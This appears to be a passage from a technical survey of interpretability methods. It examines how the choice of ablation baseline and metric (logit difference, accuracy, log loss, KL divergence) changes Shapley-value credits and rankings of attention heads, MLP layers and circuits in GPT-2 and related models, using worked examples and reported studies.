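$$\phi_Q = \tfrac{1}{3}(v_Q - v_\varnothing) + \tfrac{1}{6}(v_{QK} - v_K) + \tfrac{1}{6}(v_{QV} - v_V) + \tfrac{1}{3}(v_{QKV} - v_{KV})$$

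The formulas for K and V have the same form.

The value of a coalition is how strongly the head's output points in the direction of the right answer rather than the wrong one. To find this direction, the method passes each answer token through the model on its own and subtracts the resulting final-layer vectors. It then maps the direction into the head's output space. The credits therefore describe what the head writes, not changes in the model's predictions.

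A hypothetical name-mover head shows how the choice of prompt pair affects the split. Suppose the head scores 1 for copying "John", −1 for copying "Mary" and 0 for copying an unrelated name. Its query determines which position it attends to, and its keys work equally well on both prompts. With an unrelated-names pair, the query from x′ divides attention evenly between the two names, and the values from x′ contain neither "John" nor "Mary". With a name-swap pair, the query from x′ directs attention to "Mary", but the keys and values in the first clause don't change because the names there are the same in both prompts.

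| Channels taken from x | Unrelated names | Name swap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −1 |
| Q | 0 | 1 |
| K | 0 | −1 |
| V | 0 | −1 |
| Q, K | 0 | 1 |
| Q, V | 1 | 1 |
| K, V | 0 | −1 |
| Q, K, V | 1 | 1 |
| **Credits of Q, K, V** | **1/2, 0, 1/2** | **2, 0, 0** |

The query gets all the credit when the counterfactual input swaps the names. If the input uses unrelated names instead, the head needs both the right query and the right values, so the two channels share the credit.

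In GPT-2 small, *Circuit Fingerprints* found that the query dominates in name movers and the key dominates in S-inhibition heads. The result for name movers fits their role, since S-inhibition heads direct the name movers' attention. But it may also reflect the choice of input pairs. If the pairs changed only the second mention of the name, the values at the first two names could not have received any credit.

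The method uses the three credits to weight the connections into each head when it searches for circuits. On IOI in GPT-2 small, its circuits deviated from the full model by 0.06, compared with 0.03 for standard gradient-based methods. This comparison tests the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the Shapley weights contributed.

### Information that the replacement keeps

A counterfactual input x′ removes only the information in a component that differs between x and x′. What the two inputs share stays in place, including the sentence template, the language and the fact that the next word should be a name. This is useful for isolating one feature, but a component can have zero credit and still be essential to the task. Mueller and colleagues say that the counterfactual input largely defines the task. If x′ replaces a name with a random one, for instance, the task becomes preferring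 the right name to a random name.

Counterfactual-input ablation may not remove even the feature under study. In a name-swap pair, x′ determines x, because reversing the swap recovers the original prompt. The replacement activation therefore still contains the information needed to find the right answer, but it pushes the network toward the wrong one. Li and Janson prefer replacements that are independent of the prompt partly for this reason.

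### Finding suitable pairs

Good pairs usually take work to construct. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) notes that common circuit-finding methods need a corrupted prompt for every clean one, and it builds these with separate rules for each task. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, automates some of this work. One of its rules replaces a word with another of the same part of speech and checks that the new word is still a single token. It also filters out pairs whose lengths don't match.

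*CircuitKIT* warns against using prompt pairs with the same answer, such as paraphrases, because they give its scoring method no signal. In a Shapley game, v(N) and v(∅) would be nearly equal for such a pair, so the credits would sum to roughly zero. Individual components could still get large credits with opposite signs.

Adding random noise to the embeddings of important words avoids writing a second prompt, but it can disrupt the mechanism under study. Zhang and Nanda found that the name movers' attention to the right name averaged 0.58 on normal IOI prompts. When the researchers added noise to the second mention of the repeated name, attention to the right name fell to 0.26, with 0.21 on the other name. Restoring the S-inhibition heads' values then recovered only 0.49 of the lost logit difference, compared with all of it for name-swap pairs.

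Many behaviors have no natural counterfactual pair. For example, when the metric is the average loss on general text or the quality of a summary, no single feature is the obvious one to change. Resampling works in these cases, but a randomly chosen donor input may differ from the prompt in every respect.

### Matched donors

In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) choose donors automatically from a set of prompts, using a method called Interchange-Group Sobol Decomposition. For each prompt, they record the logit difference and each layer's direct contribution to the prediction. They put these numbers on a common scale, find the prompt's ten nearest neighbors and use one as the donor. The donor is about as difficult for the model as the original prompt, but its content can be quite different. Hand-made pairs control the content closely but don't necessarily match the difficulty.

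The method replaces the attention and MLP outputs of each layer, one at a time, at the final token. The score is the average squared change in the logit difference, divided by twice the variance of the logit difference across prompts. Comparing this score with the score from zeroing the same output is meant to distinguish components that carry content from those that only need to be active for the network to work.

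Varying what the donor shares with the prompt also reveals what information a component carries. In a test of factual recall, each prompt had a subject and a relation, such as a person and their citizenship. For GPT-2 small's first MLP layer, the score was 0.214 when the donor shared neither, 0.172 when it shared the subject and 0.081 when it shared the relation. This layer therefore seems to carry mainly information about the relation. In a later attention layer, sharing the subject reduced the score from 0.067 to 0.014.

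Matched donors would fit easily into a Shapley game, without the problems of conditional sampling. The set of donors depends on the prompt but not on the coalition, and a donor doesn't have to reproduce the kept components' activations.

However, Guo and colleagues replaced only one output at a time, so their results don't show how well matching works when most of the network is replaced. The matching also doesn't control for grammar or the type of subject, though they checked whether such differences explained their main result. On factual recall, at least, matching seems to have made little difference to which components ranked highest, since these stayed the same with 1 to 100 neighbors and with random donors.

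## Accuracy, loss and logit difference as the value of a coalition

The metric turns the output of each partly ablated network into the number v(S). Each metric keeps only part of the information in the logits, so changing the metric can change the Shapley values even when the logits for every coalition stay the same.

### One ablated output, six scores

Let z_t be the logit of token t, with r for the right answer and w for a chosen wrong one. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

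$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Accuracy is 1 if the right answer has the highest logit and 0 if it doesn't. The comparison can cover the whole vocabulary or only a few candidates. Log loss is −log p_r. The logit difference is z_r − z_w, which also equals log p_r − log p_w because the softmax denominators cancel. KL divergence compares the whole predicted distribution p with the full model's distribution q on the same prompt:

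$$D = \sum_t q_t \log\frac{q_t}{p_t}$$

Lower is better for log loss and KL divergence, so v(S) is minus the loss or minus the divergence.

Suppose a model's vocabulary has only three tokens, "John", "Mary" and "the". On an IOI prompt whose right answer is "John", the intact model gives these tokens logits of 4, 1 and 3. One ablation lowers the logit of "John" by 2, and another lowers the logits of both names by 2.

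| Metric | Intact | "John" down by 2 | Both names down by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Accuracy, two names only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy, all tokens | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of "John" | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Log loss | 0.35 | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| KL divergence from intact | 0 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Lowering only the logit of "John" removes two thirds of the logit difference. "John" still has a higher logit than "Mary", so accuracy between the two names doesn't change, but "the" now has the highest logit. Lowering the logits of both names worsens the probability, the loss and the KL divergence by almost the same amount but doesn't reduce the logit difference.

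### The metric as a second set of weights

If a component raises the right answer's logit by a small amount ε and leaves the other logits alone, the logit difference rises by ε. The log probability rises by about (1 − p_r)ε, and the probability by about p_r(1 − p_r)ε. Accuracy doesn't change unless the push tips the decision. With only two possible answers, the same push of 2 has these effects:

| Logit difference rises | Probability rises | Log loss falls by | Accuracy rises by |
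|---|---|---|---|
| from −6 to −4 | from 0.002 to 0.018 | 1.98 | 0 |
| from −1 to 1 | from 0.27 to 0.73 | 1.00 | 1 |
| from 4 to 6 | from 0.982 to 0.998 | 0.02 | 0 |

A Shapley value averages over all of these situations and weights every coalition size equally, but the metric can make some coalitions count more than others. Under log loss, most of the credit comes from coalitions that get the answer wrong. Under probability, it comes from coalitions in which the answer is uncertain. Only the logit difference gives the same push equal credit in every coalition.

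One experiment shows the effect. Heimersheim and Nanda restored activations in GPT-2 medium, layer by layer, on the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The rank of the right answer jumped at around layer 15 and its probability at around layer 17, after which the log probability barely moved. The logit difference rose only modestly at layer 17, so someone looking only at probability could overrate that layer.

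### Accuracy as a threshold

Suppose components A, B and C add 3, 2 and 2 to the logit difference, whatever else is present. Their Shapley values for the logit difference are then always 3, 2 and 2. If the answer counts as right when the logit difference is above zero, their values for accuracy depend on where the fully ablated network starts:

| Fully ablated logit difference | Intact logit difference | What makes the answer right | Accuracy credits of A, B, C |
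|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | Nothing needed | 0, 0, 0 |
| −1 | 6 | Any one component | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| −2.5 | 4.5 | A alone, or B with C | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| −3.5 | 3.5 | Any two components | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| −4.5 | 2.5 | A with B or C | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| −6 | 1 | All three components | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| −8 | −1 | Nothing is enough | 0, 0, 0 |

When accuracy is the metric, component A can receive the same credit as component B or four times as much, depending on the logit difference when all components are ablated. That starting value depends on the baseline, so the choices of baseline and metric interact. A new baseline can change accuracy credits even if it leaves every component's contribution to the logit difference unchanged.

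Averaging over many prompts smooths the threshold. If the logit differences before a component is added were spread evenly over a wide range, a component that adds *a* to the logit difference would change the decision in a share of cases proportional to *a*, and the accuracy credits would be proportional to the logit-difference credits. The spread is often much less even in real tasks. For example, GPT-2 small prefers the right name on nearly every IOI prompt, so accuracy falls only when an ablation removes the whole margin.

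Heimersheim and Nanda advise against using accuracy to explore which components matter. Many components usually contribute, and accuracy's threshold can make some of them look irrelevant or make one look solely responsible. They find accuracy more suitable for confirming a finished circuit, where the question is whether the model still gets the answer right.

Accuracy also has a floor. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) tested whether heads that matter for copying also matter for arithmetic. GPT-2 small scored 99.5% on the copying task and 0.0% on the arithmetic task. No ablation can lower a score of zero, so unchanged arithmetic accuracy can't show that a head is specific to copying. If v(N) and v(∅) are both zero in a Shapley game, the accuracy credits must sum to zero, even if the components strongly affect the logits.

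### Probability and heads that push the answer down

Probability also has a floor, which can hide components that hurt the task. Zhang and Nanda restored one head at a time in runs on counterfactual IOI prompts. With name-swap pairs, the correct name's average probability was 0.03 before they restored any head, so restoring a head could lower it by at most 0.03. Their threshold for detecting a negative effect was −0.027. L11H10, one of the two known negative name movers, had an effect of −0.022 and went undetected. They detected both negative name movers when they used logit difference.

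When the counterfactual prompt contained three unrelated names, the correct name's starting probability was only 0.0005. Probability then revealed neither negative head, but the logit difference could still reveal them. A Shapley value based on probability should detect negative heads better, because it also counts their effect in large coalitions, where the correct name has a substantial probability that they can reduce. But small coalitions would add almost nothing to a head's negative credit.

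Zhang and Nanda also compared the two metrics on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, with prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". They restored the outputs of five neighboring MLP layers at one token position at a time and summed the effects over all layers. An earlier hypothesis held that the model retrieves such facts at the last token of the subject. To test it, they divided the summed effects on the last subject token by those on the middle subject tokens:

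| How the counterfactual run differs | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Another subject replaces the original | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise on the subject's embeddings | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last subject token matters much more than the middle ones when effects are measured by probability. With logit difference, it matters less than they do if the counterfactual run uses noise, and only slightly more in the other case. A likely reason is that a low probability rises almost exponentially with the logit, which exaggerates the largest effects. These results cover single restorations at token positions, so they don't show how much Shapley values for components would change.

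### Log loss and badly wrong coalitions

Log loss cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit. If a baseline makes the network confident in a wrong answer, as in the earlier example of infinite loss from spoofing, a few coalitions can determine a component's credit. Suppose adding a component lowers the loss by 0.1 in 99 of 100 sampled coalitions and raises it by 20 in the other. Its average credit is about −0.1, although it helps in nearly every coalition. The logit difference is unbounded in both directions, so very good coalitions can offset very bad ones.

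Unbounded losses also make Shapley values harder to estimate. Ghorbani and Zou stop sampling a filter once its confidence interval shows whether it belongs in the top 100. The interval's width depends on the possible range of a marginal contribution. For accuracy, they can set this range in advance because removing a filter can't change it by more than 100 percentage points. Changes in log loss have no such limit, so anyone using the same stopping rule would have to assume one.

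### What the logit difference leaves out

When metrics disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. Their main reason is that components add vectors to the residual stream, so a component can easily add a fixed amount to the logit difference but not to a probability, where its effect depends on what the other components have already done.

The logit difference also stays the same when a component raises the logits of both names equally. Zhang and Nanda count this as an advantage, since a head that promotes all names shouldn't belong to the IOI circuit. It is a drawback when explaining why the model completes the sentence correctly, because the model also has to predict a name rather than some other word.

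Another difficulty is that the logit difference can rise because the right answer gains or because the wrong one loses. In the Pythia models that Dahiya and Blondin studied, the heads that suppress the repeated name help in the second way. In the 160-million-parameter model, such a head gives 93% of its attention from the final position to the second mention of that name. Linearity offers a simple way to separate the two effects:

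$$\phi_i(z_r - z_w) = \phi_i(z_r) - \phi_i(z_w)$$

Reporting both terms of the logit difference takes almost no extra computation, since they come from the same runs, and would help to expose components that only disrupt the network. If the fully ablated network strongly prefers the wrong name, as it does with name-swap pairs, such a component can raise the logit difference by lowering the wrong name's logit.

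When a task has several wrong answers, computing a logit difference also requires choosing what to subtract. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) studied answers in ten confidence classes and subtracted the mean logit of the nine alternatives from that of the original class. It also reported how often an intervention changed the top token, a thresholded measure of the same runs. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) likewise combined two measures on four-option questions: whether the right option ranked first, and how its logit changed relative to the mean logit of all options. The relative measure detects components that help by lowering the logits of the wrong options.

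A logit difference that uses sums instead of means can change even when no probability does. In the greater-than task, the model completes a phrase such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. Zhang and Nanda subtracted the summed logits of the earlier years from those of the later ones. For a start year ending in 45, there are 54 later two-digit endings and 45 earlier ones, so a component that adds 1 to every logit raises this metric by 9 without changing any probability. Making the logits average zero, which TransformerLens does by default, avoids this problem.

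*Beyond Patching* (2026) reports a probability difference alongside the logit difference, partly because other tokens can absorb much of the probability. For the greater-than task, it subtracts the total probability of the wrong endings from that of the right ones. The result always lies between −1 and 1 and doesn't change when every logit rises by the same amount, but it saturates as probabilities do.

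### When a metric can reverse a ranking

On a single prompt with additive contributions, changing the scale of the metric can't reverse a ranking. The proof uses a formula for the difference between two Shapley values:

$$\phi_i - \phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\})\bigr]$$

The formula follows from collecting the terms that contain v(S ∪ {i}). This value appears in φ_i with weight |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!, when i joins S, and in φ_j with a minus sign and weight (|S| + 1)!(n − |S| − 2)!/n!, when j joins S ∪ {i}. In the difference φ_i − φ_j, the two weights add up to the fraction in the formula. The same holds for v(S ∪ {j}) with the opposite sign.

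Now suppose each component k adds a fixed amount a_k to the logit difference, and the metric is an increasing function f of the result:

$$v(S) = f\Bigl(c + \sum_{k \in S} a_k\Bigr)$$

If a_i is larger than a_j, then v(S ∪ {i}) is larger than v(S ∪ {j}) for every S, so every term in the sum is positive and φ_i is larger than φ_j. Accuracy between the two answers never falls as the logit difference rises, but it can stay flat. It can therefore produce ties, as in the table of starting points, but no reversals. Probability and log loss are functions of the logit difference only if there are two possible answers, so the proof doesn't cover them when the vocabulary is larger.

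The proof also concerns signed values, but researchers often rank components by absolute value. Suppose the fully ablated logit difference is −10, and components A, B and C add 3, −2 and 8 to it. A makes the answer right only when it joins after C and before B, which happens in a sixth of all orders. B makes the answer wrong when it joins last, which happens in a third. Their accuracy credits are therefore 1/6 and −1/3, so B has the larger absolute credit even though A has the larger effect on the logit difference.

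When logit differences are averaged over prompts, a component with a larger value can have less effect on accuracy, even if the values are signed. Suppose a task has two possible answers and three prompts, one starting with a logit difference of 1 and two starting at −1. Component A adds 6 on the first prompt and nothing on the others, while component B adds 2 on each of the other two. A raises the mean logit difference by 2 and B raises it by only 4/3, but A changes no answers and B corrects two.

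| Metric, averaged over the three prompts | Credit of A | Credit of B |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 2 | 4/3 |
| Accuracy | 0 | 2/3 |
| Probability | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Reduction in log loss | 0.10 | 0.67 |

A leads on the mean logit difference because it greatly increases the model's confidence in an answer that was already correct, while B leads on every other metric because it corrects two wrong answers. The ranking on each separate prompt is still consistent with the proof.

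Averaging over baselines can have a similar effect on a single prompt. In *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, Kumar and Chandran (2021) studied logistic and probit regression, which turn a weighted sum of input features into a probability. They replaced absent features with random draws, as in resample ablation, and computed Shapley values for the sum, the probability and the yes-or-no decision. The sign of a feature's credit and the most important feature could differ among the three.

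One of their cases has two independent features, both at their averages, in a model that usually predicts "yes". Both features get zero credit for the sum, because knowing them doesn't change its expected value. But it does remove uncertainty, which raises the expected probability of "yes". With an intercept of 1 and standard deviations of 2 and 1, their probit formulas give the features credits of about 0.14 and 0.05 for the probability. The no-reversal proof fails here because v(S) depends on how much the absent features vary as well as on the sum. The same is true of resample ablation of components.

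### The right answer or the model's own answer

Log loss measures how well a coalition predicts the right answer, while KL divergence measures how well it reproduces the full model's output. The two measures conflict when the full model is wrong. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the logit difference (right minus wrong) is 0 when every component is ablated. Component A adds 1 and component B subtracts 3, so the full model's logit difference is -2 and it gives the wrong answer the higher logit.

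| Coalitions aim to match | Credit of A | Credit of B |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer (log loss) | 0.65 | −2.08 |
| The full model's output (KL divergence) | −0.23 | 0.56 |

Under KL divergence, B gets positive credit for causing the mistake, because the full model makes that mistake too, while A gets negative credit even though it helps with the task. Each metric's result is correct for what it measures, but KL credit does not measure a component's contribution to performance.

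On prompts that the model gets right, a suppressing component needn't get positive KL credit. For small changes, KL divergence behaves like the squared gap between a coalition's logit difference and the full model's. With additive contributions a_j and minus the squared gap as v(S), adding component i changes the value by a_i² plus 2a_i times the sum of the contributions still missing. Each other component is missing in half of all orders, so

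$$\phi_i = a_i^2 + a_i \sum_{j \neq i} a_j = a_i \sum_{j} a_j$$

The last sum is the intact logit difference minus the fully ablated one. If it is positive, a component that lowers the logit difference gets a negative Shapley value, even though its leave-one-out effect, a_i², is positive. KL divergence itself shows the same pattern when one component adds 4 to a starting logit difference of 0 and a second subtracts 2. The second component has a leave-one-out effect of 0.13 but a Shapley value of −0.53, because adding it first moves the output further from the full model's.

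Li and Janson prefer to compare with the full model, partly for the statistical reason that a text usually supplies only one next token, whereas the full model supplies a whole distribution. They also note that a subset of components can beat the full model on a narrow task if doing worse on that task lets the full model do better on others. Choosing components by task performance would then leave out mechanisms that shape the full model's behavior.

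If the full model predicted the true distribution perfectly, the two references would give the same result apart from a constant. Li and Janson warn that this assumption can be a poor approximation for GPT-2, because larger models reduce the log loss by more than 1. Some evidence suggests that the two references give more similar results for better models. *Understanding Layer Patching in Model Size Interpolation* (2026) compared ways of selecting layers to patch. Selecting them by KL divergence from a teacher model gave the most consistent results, but perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss, did about as well on classification. The paper attributes this to strong teachers, whose predictions carry much the same information as the labels.

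The reference can also be something other than the full model. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculated Shapley values for the image and text tokens given to vision-language models. One game measured how far each token moved the output towards the answer the model gives from the text alone. Another measured how far it moved the output away from the right answer. A token's two Shapley values tend to have the same sign when the text-only answer is wrong, but can have opposite signs when it is right.

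They combined the token credits into a score for predicting errors in the model Qwen3-VL-8B. On a benchmark where the text-only answer is usually wrong, the two games did almost equally well. The chance that an error scored higher than a correct answer was 0.991 with the text-only reference and 0.990 with the right answer. A reference without labels can therefore work when it stands in a known relation to the right answer, but this result is weak evidence about tasks where that relation varies from prompt to prompt.

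### Components that change confidence

Some components change a model's confidence without changing its top answer. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) found a head that counteracts another head's copying in a small sorting model. Ablating it left accuracy unchanged but raised the loss slightly, because the head makes the model more confident in its correct answers. Its leave-one-out credit is therefore zero when measured by accuracy but positive when measured by log loss.

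*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes entropy neurons, which change how spread out the prediction is, and token-frequency neurons, which move it towards or away from each token's general frequency. When one token-frequency neuron in Pythia 410M pushes the output towards these frequencies, the loss on correct predictions rises. The average loss can still fall, because lower confidence reduces the penalty for mistakes.

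A neuron can improve one metric, worsen another and leave a third unchanged. Suppose a model with only that neuron ablated chooses between two answers, with a logit difference of 3 on 80% of prompts and −3 on the other 20%. If restoring the neuron halves every logit, accuracy stays the same, the mean logit difference falls from 1.8 to 0.9, and the log loss improves by about 0.15. If the model's accuracy were above roughly 90%, the same neuron would make the average loss worse.

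A head can also help on one task and hurt on another. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) studied heads linked to how models pick up a task from examples in the prompt. One of them, L11H4, directly lowered the correct answer's logit on two rule-based tasks, but zeroing it on a vocabulary task lowered the logit of the correct antonym, so the head had been helping there. Because Shapley values are linear, the value over a mixture of such tasks averages the positive and negative credits, and a value near zero could hide two strong effects.

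### Accuracy and adversarial vulnerability

Ghorbani and Zou calculated Neuron Shapley values in Inception-v3 for two metrics, fixing the output of each removed filter at its mean. The first metric was accuracy. The second was an adversary's success rate minus the accuracy on clean images, where the adversary made tiny changes to each image so that the network would assign it to a randomly chosen wrong class. The rank correlation between the two sets of values was only 0.3.

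The adversarial metric subtracts accuracy from the attack's success. Because Shapley values are linear in the metric, each filter's adversarial value is its credit for the attack's success minus its credit for accuracy. This subtraction alone would tend to make the correlation between adversarial value and accuracy credit negative. The positive correlation of 0.3 therefore suggests that filters useful for accuracy are often useful to the adversary too, and it probably understates the overlap.

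Most filters have values near zero, so noise could also lower the correlation, but on a smaller network the values from the fast method had a rank correlation of 0.988 with those from slower sampling. Removing the top filters under each metric also had different effects. Removing the 16 filters with the highest adversarial values cut the attack's success from nearly 100% to 0.1%, while clean accuracy fell only from 74% to 67%. Removing the top 20 filters for accuracy cut accuracy to 8%.

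### Stopping when the network is nearly dead

Ghorbani and Zou save computation by ignoring contributions once accuracy falls below a threshold. Inception-v3 reaches this threshold after losing about 10% of its filters, so the method skips more than 90% of the runs. Their appendices give the threshold as 20% in one place and 10% in another. For SqueezeNet, a smaller network that detects gender in photographs, they set it at 60%, roughly the accuracy of always guessing the more common class.

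This shortcut suits accuracy because accuracy can't fall much further once the network is guessing. Along any one order, the skipped contributions add up to the accuracy at the stopping point minus the accuracy of the fully ablated network. With a threshold of 20%, that sum is at most about 20 percentage points for Inception-v3, compared with about 74 for all contributions. Individual skipped contributions could still be large if they canceled out, but accuracy seldom recovers once most of the network is missing.

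A logit difference can keep changing long after accuracy has reached chance. On IOI with name-swap pairs, it ends about as far below zero as it started above, so stopping ablation at zero would leave out half of the total change. With unrelated names, the fully ablated value is near zero, but the logit difference can fall below zero partway through and then rise again. For instance, overwriting the known circuit lowers it by more than overwriting every head does. Stopping at zero would miss the later rise and the negative contributions that cause it.

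Log loss has the same problem, since a network that guesses no better than chance can still become more confidently wrong. For either metric, a cutoff based on the number of components left, like the one in *Shapley Head Pruning*, is safer than one based on the score because it excludes the same coalition sizes in every order. The result is still not a true Shapley value.

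## Measured cases where component rankings change

Small worked examples show that changing the baseline can change how components rank. For trained networks, the evidence comes from studies that ablated the same parts in several ways. Li and Janson, and Guo and colleagues, did this for single components. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) did it for published circuits in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. These studies all measured leave-one-out effects or the value of a single coalition rather than Shapley values, which take far more runs.

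### What carries over to Shapley values

A leave-one-out effect supplies only 1/156 of a Shapley value for GPT-2 small's 156 components, so two baselines can agree on every leave-one-out effect and still rank components differently. Suppose a network has components A, B and C, and the two baselines give the same value to the intact network and to every coalition with one component missing. They differ only when two are missing:

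| Baseline | v({A}) | v({B}) | v({A, C}) | v({B, C}) | Leave-one-out effect, A minus B | Shapley value, A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 | −1 |

In a large game, the value of one coalition has almost no direct weight in a component's Shapley value. For example, a circuit of 26 heads out of 144 is one of about 5 × 10²⁷ coalitions of that size that contain a given head. The circuit's value is still a useful sample of how the network behaves when most of it is missing. It also has a large weight if the circuit C and the remaining components are treated as two players. In that game, if a new baseline raises v(C) by 1 and leaves the other values unchanged, the circuit's Shapley value rises by 1/2.

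The value of the empty coalition carries over exactly, because the credits add up to v(N) − v(∅).

### Six baselines for 156 components

Li and Janson measured the leave-one-out effect of each of GPT-2 small's 156 components on IOI under six baselines, always using KL divergence from the full model as the metric. They then compared each baseline's component ranking with the one from counterfactual-input ablation, which took activations from prompts with different names.

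The table gives the rank correlations between the two baselines' component scores. The next column estimates how many pairs of components the two baselines rank in opposite orders, assuming that the scores follow a bivariate normal distribution after rescaling. The last two columns give each baseline's loss divided by the loss under optimal ablation, which replaces each component's output with the constant that minimizes the loss.

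| Baseline | Rank correlation with counterfactual | Pairs in opposite order | Average loss, relative to optimal | Loss for the median component, relative to optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 29% | 16.7 | 9.0 |
| Mean | 0.825 | 18% | 11.6 | 3.0 |
| Resample | 0.828 | 18% | 16.0 | 5.6 |
| Mean over counterfactual prompts | 0.833 | 18% | 11.8 | 3.2 |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 13% | 1 | 1 |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 0% | 8.5 | 1.1 |

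Zero ablation stands out from the other baselines, probably because it removes whatever a component writes on every prompt, while all the others leave a constant output in place. Moving the heads' value biases into the layer biases could change the zero-ablation figure but would not change the others.

Mean and resample ablation agree with the counterfactual ranking about equally well, although resampling increases the loss much more. A baseline can therefore inflate the losses without making the ranking agree less with the counterfactual one. For example, multiplying every component's loss by the same factor would leave the order unchanged.

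These correlations measure agreement with one reference, which may not be correct. Li and Janson consider counterfactual inputs perhaps the best earlier way to isolate the loss of information, but they argue that optimal ablation may do it better. A correlation over all 156 components also weights differences among components that hardly matter as heavily as differences among important ones, so a value of 0.590 doesn't show whether the top five components changed.

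The last two columns suggest that the baseline matters most for a minority of components. The average counterfactual loss is 8.5 times the average optimal loss, but for the median component the ratio is 1.1. At least half of the components have a similar or lower loss under counterfactual ablation, so the gap between the averages must come from the rest, probably from a few with large effects.

Li and Janson found a stronger contrast when they tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL. The prompts named a subject and asked for one of its attributes, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. Li and Janson removed information from the input by either adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens or replacing those embeddings with a fitted constant. They then restored the outputs of five neighboring attention layers at the last token and measured how much of the lost probability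 came back.

With the constant, restoring layers 30–34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability. With noise, no group of five layers recovered more than 20.2%. For groups centered on layers 15–23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The best group recovered about 25 times as much as these middle layers with the constant, but only about 3 times as much with noise.

With the constant, they could also identify single layers, as layers 30, 32 and 34 each recovered more than 8% alone. Single layers had very small effects with noise, possibly because noise leaves part of the subject's information in place. The right answer had an average probability of 30.6% on the original prompts, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant. This experiment restored components in a damaged run, so it corresponds most closely to marginal contributions in small coalitions.

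### The first MLP layer in factual recall

The rank of GPT-2 small's first MLP layer appears to depend on the ablation baseline. Guo and colleagues ranked the model's 24 attention and MLP layers on factual recall by their effect at the final token. The first MLP layer ranked ninth under zero ablation but first when activations were replaced with those from matched donor prompts. In one example, the prompt was "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" and the donor was "Cologne Carnival can be found in". Inserting the donor's activation moved "Yahoo" from first to 95th place among the predicted next tokens.

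However, an appendix to the same paper suggests that the baseline did not cause this reversal. It scores every replacement in the same way, by the scaled average squared change in the logit difference:

| Replacement | First MLP layer | Tenth attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| Matched donor | 0.170 | 0.038 |
| Mean | 0.103 | 0.027 |
| Zero | 0.078 | 0.009 |

The zero-ablation scores follow from the differences that Guo and colleagues report. In the appendix, the first MLP layer ranks first under all three replacements, so its ninth place in the main text probably comes from a different way of scoring the zero-ablation runs.

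Averaging signed changes instead of squared ones could cause such a change in rank. If zeroing a layer raises the logit difference by 2 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half, the average change is 0 but the average squared change is 4. The layer would rank low by the signed average and high by the squared one, even with the same baseline. Whatever the cause, this case is weak evidence that the baseline alone can move a component from ninth place to first.

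The sizes of the scores still depend on the baseline. Suppose a fixed linear read-out turns a layer's output into a number with mean m and variance V. The average squared changes are then

$$\text{donor: } 2V, \qquad \text{mean: } V, \qquad \text{zero: } V + m^2$$

By this measure, replacing a component's output with one from an independent donor does twice as much damage as replacing it with the mean, because both the original output and the donor's vary. Part of the difference between donor and mean scores would therefore arise even if the network processed both replacements normally. For the first MLP layer, the measured ratio is 1.7, fairly close to 2.

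The zero-ablation scores don't fit this model, which implies that zeroing always does at least as much damage as mean ablation. Zeroing did less damage in both layers, although Guo and colleagues call mean ablation the gentler of the two. A fixed read-out is a poor approximation here because the answer tokens differ between prompts and later layers respond nonlinearly.

The two layers also kept the same order when the donors changed greatly. In another set of runs, the first MLP layer scored 0.181 with matched donors, 0.202 with random ones, 0.196 with IOI prompts and 0.101 with random noise. The tenth attention layer scored 0.044, 0.048, 0.083 and 0.033, respectively, so the MLP layer's score was always at least twice as high. But this advantage is specific to the task. On IOI, replacing the first MLP layer's output with a donor's did less damage than zeroing it, and attention in the tenth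 and eleventh layers was more sensitive to donor content.

Guo and colleagues also tested their ranking by keeping only its top two layers, the first MLP layer and the tenth attention layer, and zeroing the other 22. GPT-2 small then answered 70.0% of the prompts correctly and retained 78.5% of its original logit difference. With the top two layers from the zero-ablation ranking instead, it answered 57.4% correctly and retained 26.4% of the logit difference.

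Each result is the value of one two-player coalition under a zero baseline. Choosing layers by their single-layer effects gave a worse pair for that game when the effects were measured with zeros than when they were measured with donors. This is direct evidence that leave-one-out rankings can poorly predict the values of small coalitions, even when both use the same baseline.

### A connection that carries only position

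Miller and colleagues report a clearer reversal in X-Proportion, a tiny transformer. A compiler produced its weights directly from a short program, so the correct mechanism is known. At each position in a string of letters, the network outputs the proportion of letters so far that are "x".

The network has two layers with one attention head each, but the program doesn't need the first head or the second MLP layer. The second head uses only the position of each token from its direct connection to the input, and no information about the letters.

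Zeroing the connection destroys the position information, so the connection is essential. Activations from another string of the same length contain the same position information, so resampling changes nothing the head uses.

This result also holds for Shapley values. Under resampling, the connection makes no difference in any coalition, so it is a null player and its Shapley value is zero. Under zero ablation, it is not a null player, because removing it from the intact network changes the output.

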